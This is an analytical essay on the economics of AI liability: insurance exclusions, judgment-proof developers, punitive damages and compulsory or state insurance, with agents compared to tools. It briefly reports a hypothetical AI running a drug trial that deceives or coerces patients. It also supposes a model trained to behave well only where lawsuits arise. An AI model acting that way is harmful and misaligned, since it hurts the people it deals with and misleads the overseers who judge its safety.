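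Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI from future policies but doesn't require them to, and most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to its developers.

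Insurers tend to refuse coverage when they can't work out the price, or when one event could bankrupt them. When they expect high losses, they can charge a high price, and they routinely cover old drivers and houses on hurricane coasts. A refusal to cover AI therefore doesn't by itself show that insurers expect enormous losses. CSIS cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable: insurers don't know the largest possible loss, don't know how often losses will occur, and can't see how their customers use the technology.

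Suppose half the businesses that apply for insurance supervise their agents well and can expect $0.2 million of claims a year, while the other half are careless and can expect $1.8 million. The average is $1 million, so an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone $1.1 million. The careful businesses then go without insurance, and the insurer loses $0.7 million on each careless one that stays. It could raise the price to $2 million and insure only the careless, or it could exclude AI from its coverage. Better inspection would make both groups insurable without changing the harm either causes.

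Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could also lead to thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20, so $20 million of capital is nearly always enough. If every failure comes from the same model, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of a thousand and nothing in the others. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs 500 times as much capital in the second case.

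An exclusion therefore doesn't show whether the insurer expects a large loss, expects a small one or has no estimate. Mosaic, another insurer, has called the technology too much of a "black box". Insurers similarly excluded cyber risks in the late 1990s, and a separate market for cyber policies followed in the 2010s.

Insurance exclusions can still affect whether AI firms build agents or tools by changing what customers want. Advisers quoted by Riedenstein tell companies that may lose their cover to keep people in control of high-impact decisions, which amounts to using AI as a tool. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were concerned about errors. If uninsured customers buy fewer agents, the agent premium shrinks even though developers' own liability stays the same.

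### Comparing the two sides

A developer would owe $300 million a year for harm from autonomy if claims over its agents' own actions equalled OpenAI's entire reported insurance cover. The public claims described above are far smaller, so this assumption favours the case for liability. Price cuts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by twice that amount between the second and third quarters.

| | Low | Middle | High |
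|---|---|---|---|
| Agent revenue | $12 billion | $34 billion | $54 billion |
| Liability as a share of agent revenue | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Agent premium | $1.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth in liability needed to reverse the choice | 4 times | 24 times | 57 times |

In the middle case, the developer would prefer the tool only if liability for autonomy grew about 24-fold or the premium fell to $300 million, which would require the tool to earn about 98% as much revenue as the agent. If the developer had to pay an amount equal to the copyright settlement every year, and only for agents, that would be enough to make the tool preferable in the low case, but it would equal only about a fifth of the premium in the middle case.

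The $300 million is a poor guide to the future for several reasons. It reflects current, mostly fault-based law, and Aguirre's strict liability would raise it. It excludes confidential settlements. Suits take years, so today's claims mostly concern older products with fewer users. CSIS cites data in which the total number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% in the most recent year covered. If payments grew at that rate and the premium stayed the same, a 24-fold increase would take almost four years. The premium is unlikely to stay the same, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier.

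A larger weakness is that the legal record contains only ordinary harms, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Three years without one is weak evidence of safety, since that would happen 99.7% of the time if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 and 97% of the time if it were 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, a $5 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $50 billion a year, more than any premium in the table.

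In the running example, the firm's choice depends on that estimate. The liability gap of $5.75 billion is smaller than the middle case's premium of $7.1 billion, so at that premium the firm would build the agent even if every victim could collect in full. It would switch to the tool if it put the agent's yearly chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 790 instead of 1 in 1,000, provided it expected to pay the $5 trillion.

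## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In the running example, a firm can pay $5 trillion for a catastrophe, but AI developers own far less than that. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages a court could award. Once damages exceed what the firm can pay, further harm costs it nothing, so the law gives it no reason to prevent that harm.

### How limited assets weaken liability

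The model of care described earlier assumed that injurers always pay in full. Shavell drops that assumption in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *A* be the injurer's assets, while *x*, *p(x)* and *h* again stand for spending on care, the chance of an accident and the harm. If *h* is larger than *A*, an accident costs the injurer only *A*. A firm that cares only about its average profit therefore minimizes

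*x* + *p(x)* × min(*A*, *h*)

where min(*A*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The cost to society is still *x* + *p(x)h*. Lowering the chance of an accident by one percentage point saves society 1% of *h* but saves the firm only 1% of *A*, so the firm stops spending on care too soon. If it has few enough assets, it spends nothing.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a firm can choose among three levels of care.

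| Yearly spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to society | Cost to a firm with $50 million | Cost to a firm with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $6 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $3 million | 2% | $5 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |

The best choice for society is to spend $3 million on care. A firm with at least $100 million would make that choice under strict liability, because it bears the whole cost. The firm with $50 million spends only $1 million, and the firm with $10 million spends nothing.

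More of these firms take proper care under a negligence rule. If the court requires $3 million of care, the firm with $50 million can spend that sum and owe nothing, or spend $1 million and face a total cost of $3.5 million, so it chooses to be careful. With these numbers, a firm needs about $67 million in assets before strict liability makes it take proper care, but only $40 million under negligence. Firms with less than $40 million are careless under both rules. Shavell explains that proper care removes all liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

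Strict liability becomes the better rule when the question is whether a firm should carry on the activity at all. Suppose the activity earns $4 million a year before the costs of care and harm, but costs society $5 million a year even with proper care. It should stop. Under strict liability, a firm with more than $60 million in assets stops, but a firm with $50 million continues because its own cost is only $3.5 million. Under negligence, no firm stops, however rich it is, because it can avoid liability by spending $3 million on care and keep the remaining $1 million. Strict liability is therefore better for steering firms from agents to tools, but it works only on firms that can pay for the harm they cause.

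Insurance could make up for missing assets, but Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets insures fully against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses it could not have paid itself. An injurer who doesn't mind risk therefore buys no cover. The low insurance limits described in the previous section may reflect this weak demand as well as insurers' reluctance to sell.

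Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes the economist T. Randolph Beard's point that a firm might take too much care if an accident would bankrupt it. Some of the money the firm spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims, so precautions cost it slightly less than their full price. But this discount is only as large as the chance of an accident. For a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the discount is 0.1%, far too little to offset the weaker incentive to take care that comes from having limited assets.

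### The running example with $500 billion

Suppose the firm in the running example has $500 billion in assets and no significant insurance. It can still pay for all its ordinary harms, but only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe.

| Per year | If the firm can pay in full | If the firm has $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment for a catastrophe, agent | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected payment for a catastrophe, tool | $0.05 billion | $0.005 billion |
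| Difference in ordinary harms | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Liability gap | $5.75 billion | $1.3 billion |

The agent premium is $4 billion, so the firm builds the agent. Aguirre's exemption for careful toolmakers would raise the gap in expected liability between the agent and the tool to only $1.5 billion. Under ordinary strict liability, the firm would prefer the tool only if it estimated the agent's yearly chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 155 instead of 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe causing $50 trillion in damage wouldn't change the firm's choice, because it would still lose only what it has and so would still expect to pay $0.5 billion a year.

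Ordinary harms now account for 62% of the gap, up from 14%, so the earlier doubts about autonomy and everyday accidents matter much more. If the tool caused $1 billion of ordinary harm and the agent $0.2 billion, as in the earlier variation, a firm with $500 billion in assets would expect to pay about $0.3 billion a year less in damages for the agent than for the tool. Strict liability would then push the firm toward the agent, even though the agent is a hundred times as likely to cause the catastrophe.

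The personal penalties for executives in Aguirre's plan partly address this problem, because a company's bankruptcy wouldn't protect its executives from prosecution. Shavell likewise suggests that the fear of prison can influence people who have too little money at stake. But an executive who had taken ordinary care would escape the plan's penalties, and could still risk causing harm that the company couldn't pay for.

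### Keeping assets out of reach

Shavell treats a firm's assets as given, but a firm can reduce them before a claim arrives. One way is secured debt, which gives a lender first claim on particular property. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of equipment, borrows $90 million against it and pays the cash to its shareholders. If an accident bankrupts the firm and the equipment is sold for $100 million, the lender takes the first $90 million, and the victims share the remaining $10 million with any other creditors. A firm can get a similar result by renting what it needs and paying out its profits every year. Courts can sometimes reverse payments that a firm made to escape its creditors, but this is harder when the firm made them years before anyone was hurt.

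A larger firm can put the risky work in a subsidiary. The law normally treats a subsidiary as a separate company, so people the subsidiary harms can't collect from the parent. If the firm in the running example moved its agent business into a subsidiary with $50 billion, the expected payment for a catastrophe would fall to $0.05 billion a year, and the liability gap would fall to about $0.85 billion.

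This would be harder for an AI developer than for a factory owner. A parent that trained the model might be liable for its own conduct, and under joint and several liability it could owe all the damages. The parent would have to give the subsidiary real control over the model and the staff who work on it, which it may not want to do if the same model runs the rest of its business.

### Evidence from polluters and oil drillers

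Firms in other hazardous industries seem to have split up in this way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers such as toxic exposure at work, where disease may appear decades later. The delay gives a company time to hand the dangerous task to a small firm that will have closed, or will have little money, by the time the victims sue. In a statistical analysis of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked the changes in liability law in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors.

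The number of small firms might have risen even if no firm was trying to avoid liability. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) models an industry in which every firm can pay its damages in full. If harm rises faster than output, so that a plant twice as big does more than twice the damage, stricter liability can make large plants more expensive per unit of output than small ones. Existing firms then shrink, and new firms enter to fill the space they leave. These new firms take proper care and pay for the harm they cause.

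*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across US states that adopted strict liability for toxic waste at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number didn't necessarily grow. These findings support the case for liability, since the rule worked overall even though some firms could escape part of it.

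Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, test more cleanly what happens when a parent company no longer has to pay. Under the US law on toxic waste sites, some federal courts had made parents pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if they were merely able to control the subsidiary. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling changed the law in some regions but changed it little in others, where courts already used a narrow test. This let Akey and Appel compare plants across the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

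In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to plants elsewhere. They also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes to prevent pollution. Their output and employment barely changed. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's model predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The effect is modest, but it shows that companies respond to cleanup bills that may be many years away.

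Those bills can easily exceed what a polluter has. Akey and Appel report that the US Environmental Protection Agency claimed a total of $10.5 billion from Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

A study of major chemical corporations found a much larger difference, with each extra layer of subsidiaries associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. That figure is less useful for judging cause and effect, because companies with especially dirty plants have more reason to add layers.

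Akey and Appel found a change in care but not in the amount of activity, and the choice between agents and tools is more like a choice of activity than of care. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides evidence on activity. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas driller to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state could draw on if the driller disappeared without cleaning up. Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licenses, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule applied to them, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that didn't yet need them.

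The bond should have changed little for drillers that already expected to pay for their damage. Boomhower found that it changed little for large drillers but had large effects among small ones. The share of all firms leaving the industry that year rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had operated, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison.

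Some small drillers had apparently stayed in business only because they could avoid paying for the damage they caused. The firms with the worst environmental records left the industry, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), but most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. A rule that made AI developers prove they could pay might have a similar result. Agents could move from poor companies to rich ones, and only the least profitable agents would disappear.

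The bonds didn't end the problem in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no owner in 2025 because their companies were bankrupt or gone. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the state's bill for dealing with such wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026.

Large companies can also sell a liability along with the asset. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with little revenue were especially likely to be sold, and to go to firms with less revenue. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), which summarizes their work on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells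 that had stayed with the same owner. Some sales have a legitimate purpose, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well running at a profit. An AI developer could likewise sell its riskiest product line to a smaller company, for legitimate reasons or to avoid liability. A later section covers the related problem of deployers with few assets.

### Whether AI developers can pay

Trout, who also led the study of agent insurance discussed earlier, asks whether developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure as the most that insurers could plausibly cover, because he estimates that no company has more insurance than that in total. It isn't an estimate of the harm AI could do, and it equals only 0.4% of the harm from the catastrophe in the running example.

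Using finances from mid-2025 or earlier, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would pass easily. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, similarly large yearly revenue and a market value in the trillions. Many startups would probably not pass. Mistral, for example, had a valuation of about $6 billion and yearly revenue of about $30 million. Startups also own mostly algorithms and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and their employees can leave. California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors stayed calm. He thought xAI was financially safer, because Elon Musk's fortune backed it and it might own billions of dollars' worth of chips.

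A startup's valuation can be a poor guide to how much money people with claims against it will be able to recover. Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI companions, was once valued at more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

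That is about 3% of the old valuation, and less than a third of what Wolf River Electric demanded from Google. The sale still needs a court's approval, so no claimant can have received any of the price yet. Any families with unpaid claims will have to share the company's money with its other creditors. The service will keep running. A buyer in this kind of sale can usually take over a business free of most old claims, so bankruptcy can leave victims without full compensation while the product stays on the market. Character.AI's product was a chatbot, so its failure is evidence about ability to pay, not about the dangers of autonomy.

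Anthropic has become far better able to pay a large judgment since Trout put its valuation at about $60 billion. In November 2026 it sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If even a quarter of the proceeds went to the company, that money alone would cover a $20 billion judgment.

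OpenAI is harder to judge. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so $20 billion is less than it loses in six months at that rate. Investors have funded losses of that size, but they expect the spending to produce growth. A payment to victims would not produce growth, and the event that led to it might make investors doubt the whole business.

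Anthropic also has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If the company collapsed, some of these commitments could become claims against it, although suppliers could resell much of the capacity. If a bankrupt developer had $50 billion left and owed $100 billion to victims and $400 billion to suppliers, with all claims ranked equally, the victims would receive $10 billion. The suppliers' claims reduce what the victims receive but don't weaken deterrence much, because the shareholders lose everything either way.

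Trout mainly objects that Shavell's model counts only what a firm owns today. A firm can also lose the future profits it expects, which its stock market value roughly measures, and its owners may care about more than money. If the firm in the running example would lose $1.75 trillion in a catastrophe instead of $500 billion, the gap rises from $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion. However, the firm would choose the tool only if it stood to lose $3.2 trillion.

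Some of the market value would disappear even without a lawsuit, as customers left and governments stepped in. Shareholders have the same reason to avoid a catastrophe whatever causes their losses, but liability law adds only the losses that courts impose. The engineers and managers who choose what to build may have less to lose than the shareholders, since they can take their skills to another company.

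Trout puts more weight on competition than on limited assets, which he concludes are not the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He is probably right about those sums, which are small compared with what the companies hope to earn. But that doesn't show how a company would behave if it were liable for trillions of dollars.

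A firm's limited assets matter more when the disasters that agents are likely to cause are larger. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies once property damage reaches $1 billion, and the richest developers could pay many times that. Suppose the agent in the running example had a 1-in-10 yearly chance of doing $50 billion of damage, instead of a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion, and the tool's chance were again a hundred times smaller. The agent's expected harm would still be $5 billion a year. But a firm with $500 billion could pay for one such disaster in full, so the liability gap would return to $5.75 billion and the firm would build the tool.

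## Rare catastrophes and ways to make firms count them

A firm that could pay for a catastrophe might still give it too little weight when deciding what to build. In the running example, a firm able to pay in full builds the tool only because it treats the expected cost of a catastrophe, $5 billion a year, like any other cost. If its managers counted less than about 65% of that sum, the liability gap would fall below the $4 billion agent premium, and the firm would build the agent.

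### Why managers discount rare losses

In his study of AI developers and insurance, Trout collects several explanations for why people neglect very unlikely disasters. They tend to treat a tiny probability either as zero or as much larger than it is. They judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an AI catastrophe. Optimists may accept an estimate of the average risk but believe their own risk is lower. In the running example, a firm that rounds 1 in 1,000 down to zero sees a liability gap of only $0.8 billion, all of it from ordinary harms.

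A developer's own records could make this worse. Trout and colleagues think that incidents per use of AI are becoming rarer while the worst incidents are becoming more serious. Managers who watch the incident rate would see progress even if the risk of a catastrophe were rising.

Some managers will overestimate the risk instead, but competition gives the most influence to those who worry least. Suppose five developers face the choice in the running example, and estimate the agent's yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 200, 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000. Their average estimate is about 1 in 575, which favors the tool, but the two most optimistic developers still build agents. Trout compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

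Most of the research behind these explanations is about individuals buying insurance. Trout cites work on managers that finds the same biases in firms, though older firms in industries that have already had disasters handle rare risks better. Even insurers have neglected a rare risk. Before the September 11 attacks, they typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

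The American nuclear industry provides a closer parallel to AI liability. In 1975 Congress made all reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, with payment due only after the accident. This gave operators a reason to police one another, but they didn't set up an effective body to do it until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They may have taken the liability seriously while each hoped that the others would do the policing. The accident also brought public anger and stricter regulation, which could explain why they acted then. Still, the possibility of a large payment wasn't enough to get them to act before the accident.

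Managers can also neglect a rare loss even when they judge it correctly. Trout quotes John Downer, who argues in his work on catastrophic technologies that managers who hold a post for a few years and answer to investors every quarter have little reason to prevent very rare accidents. The firm in the running example earns an extra $20 billion before liability over five years by building agents, and there is a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Paying managers in shares would help only if investors took the risk into account.

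Hope of a government bailout has the same effect. Governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. In the running example, the firm builds the agent if its managers see more than about a 35% chance that the state would pay the whole bill. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but, as far as Trout could tell, received little other help. An AI catastrophe might also lead voters to demand punishment instead of a bailout. Trout therefore treats the hope of a bailout as a danger that is growing but not yet established.

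### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains the calculation. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add to the compensation a share of the expected cost of catastrophes that nobody could pay for. It would do this only if precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk.

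Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the deception suggests that the developer released a system it had failed to align with human intentions. If a reasonable developer would have seen a one-in-a-million chance that the system would cause human extinction, the punitive damages would total a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

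Each plaintiff would receive

*N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *ē*)

where *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to collect, *c* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C* is the total harm that developers can compensate. The elasticity *e* measures the link between the plaintiff's injury and the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. The average elasticity across all the harms is *ē*.

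When the firm in the running example has $500 billion, it expects to pay only $0.5 billion of the $5 billion a year, so *N* is $4.5 billion for the agent. If courts spread this evenly over the agent's $1 billion of ordinary claims, they award $4.50 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. For the tool, *N* is only $0.045 billion. The agent then costs the firm $6 billion a year and the tool $0.25 billion, which restores the gap of $5.75 billion. Punitive damages therefore widen the gap between agents and tools as well as rewarding care. They also replace a loss that may not happen in the managers' lifetimes with a yearly expense.

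The formula doesn't call for an even spread, though. An agent that deletes the wrong file may reveal nothing about the risk of catastrophe. If only a fifth of the agent's ordinary harm is linked to that risk, the whole $4.5 billion falls on $0.2 billion of claims, a ratio of 22.5 to 1.

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation, agent | Punitive damages per year | Liability gap | The firm builds |
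|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.3 billion | Agent |
| 4.5 to 1 on all ordinary claims | $4.5 billion | $5.75 billion | Tool |
| 4 to 1 on all ordinary claims | $4 billion | $5.25 billion | Tool |
| 22.5 to 1 on the linked fifth | $4.5 billion | $5.75 billion | Tool |
| 9 to 1 on the linked fifth | $1.8 billion | $3.05 billion | Agent |

US courts would probably not allow the 22.5. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that anything above 4 to 1 might be close to the limit. It left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act does little economic damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's awards would go further by charging for harm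 to outsiders that hasn't happened.

Punitive damages also currently require malice or recklessness, as Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A careful developer that owed compensation under strict liability would therefore owe no punitive damages. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

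Juries would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could carry out particular catastrophic plans and how likely it would be to do so, then add up the expected harm. Each side would bring its own experts. He told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate, provided their errors aren't consistently too high or too low. That is right for a firm that cares about averages. In the example, juries could even underestimate somewhat, since the firm would switch to the tool once punitive damages averaged $2.75 billion a year. But if they consistently put the chance of catastrophe at half its true value, the firm would keep building agents.

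In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects estimates to vary so much from case to case that developers may consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety work.

The scheme also needs warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability would not deter a catastrophic risk without them. In the running example, the gap would fall back to $1.3 billion. Rare warning shots are also a problem. If one happens every ten years on average, the court must award $45 billion when it does, and managers again face a loss that will probably fall to their successors. If one happens every 200 years, the award would have to be $900 billion, which the firm doesn't have. The firm can pay only if a warning shot is at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

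Developers might respond by suppressing the warnings. Suppose a firm halves its ordinary harms, from $1 billion to $0.5 billion a year, through changes that do nothing about the catastrophe. Under Weil's formula it saves only the $0.5 billion in compensation, because *N* hasn't changed and the punitive addition to each remaining claim doubles. If the law instead fixed the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages at 4.5 to 1, the same changes would save $2.75 billion. A constitutional ceiling would turn the formula into a fixed ratio whenever it applied, restoring the incentive that Weil designed the formula to avoid. Even without a ceiling, a developer that eliminated the linked accidents would owe no punitive damages. It could try to do this by training its model to behave well in the situations that lead to lawsuits, whatever the model might do elsewhere.

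Economic theory gives the approach partial support. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model products that share control with their users, such as partly self-driving cars, and carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. They find that making the producer pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy, as graded liability is meant to do, and benefit society, even if it also weakens research and development. A well-designed rule can also produce the right balance of research when that research makes the AI safer in general, but liability can't achieve the best outcome when research can target the extreme risk alone. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

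The running example suggests why. Suppose a safety program costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of catastrophe but prevents no ordinary harm. It reduces society's expected losses by $2.5 billion a year. A firm that pays punitive damages at a fixed ratio of 4.5 to 1 on ordinary claims saves only $0.25 billion, from its reduced exposure to the catastrophe, so it doesn't fund the program. Under Weil's formula, its punitive damages would also fall by $2.25 billion and the program would pay for itself, but only if juries recognized that the risk had fallen.

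### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead make developers insure against catastrophes, so that they pay a premium every year. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can observe how careful the person is, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points lowers the premium by $500. Without insurance, the same reduction would lower expected liability by only $100.

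If the insurer can't observe how careful customers are, it can't lower the premium for those who take more care. Customers also have less reason to be careful than they would without insurance, because the insurer bears most of the potential loss. Compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up the activity. Either requirement can also exclude people who can't afford to comply, even if their activity is worth more than the harm it does. Shavell models individuals, though he expects most of the conclusions to hold for firms.

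Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could observe how carefully an AI developer works, because insurers have struggled to do the same in cybersecurity. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details. They set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also brought in lawyers early after an attack, partly to keep information out of later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers reduced their customers' liability more than their risk, and expect the same with many AI systems.

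Trout replies that even crude prices can influence how much of a risky activity firms undertake. Shavell's example supports him, because the $5,000 premium discourages people who would gain less than that from the activity, even if the insurer knows nothing about how careful they are. An insurer can affect a firm's choice between an agent and a tool if it knows which one the firm sells and charges more for the agent. Telling the two apart is easier than judging the quality of a developer's safety work, although a firm that disguises an agent as a tool could fool an insurer as well as a regulator.

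Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years of operation. A 1992 study of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Shavell's model calls for this kind of inspection and pricing, but a reactor stays much the same for decades, while a developer may replace its AI model within months.

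Trout wants a similar specialist for AI. His mandate would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more each. Insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological weapons, as they normally would. Developers couldn't use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge the parent's decisions. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, Trout expects developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the state could force insurers into a pool. He argues that a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million would achieve much less, because insurers would sell small policies and learn what to charge from the claims that followed.

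A mutual could make its members more careful by inspecting them and sharing what it learned, but it would barely change the choice between agents and tools. Suppose the firm with $500 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, about the most that Trout thinks any company could obtain. At a fair price, insuring the agent's 1-in-1,000 chance of a $20 billion claim would cost $20 million a year, and the tool's premium would be $200,000. The liability gap would therefore stay at about $1.3 billion.

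Insurers would charge more than a fair price for such an uncertain risk. They told Trout that policies of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At 10%, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. Even if the toolmaker paid nothing, the gap would reach only $3.3 billion. Most of the increase would come from the insurers' uncertainty rather than the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would matter more for a startup with few assets, which might abandon an agent because it couldn't afford the cover, much as small drillers left the industry when Texas required bonds.

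A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would raise far more money by making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt rival couldn't pay. Five firms with $500 billion each could pay $2.5 trillion. But the firm that caused the catastrophe would still lose only its own $500 billion, so its gap between agent and tool would stay at $1.3 billion. The proposal would work only if the other four firms could see the danger and stop it. US nuclear reactor operators, who share liability in a similar way, were slow to police one another.

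### The state as insurer of last resort

The state could charge developers for risks that private insurers can't cover. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, every developer that trained a model above a threshold of computing power would pay the government a fee based on the expected harm, and the government would cover catastrophic losses. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so for that risk the fee would be only a tax. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee could be charged before any smaller harm occurred and without a plaintiff, and the Supreme Court's limits on punitive ratios don't apply to it.

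Governments have rarely priced such coverage well. The US terrorism insurance program charges an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack. In the original nuclear program, the government set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. Trout points out that this could influence how large a plant an operator built, but not how safely the operator ran it.

Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 20% of the group to put a risk above 1 in 1,000, and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly,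 as long as they think most of the others are honest too. Developers would still have billions of dollars at stake in a low estimate, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

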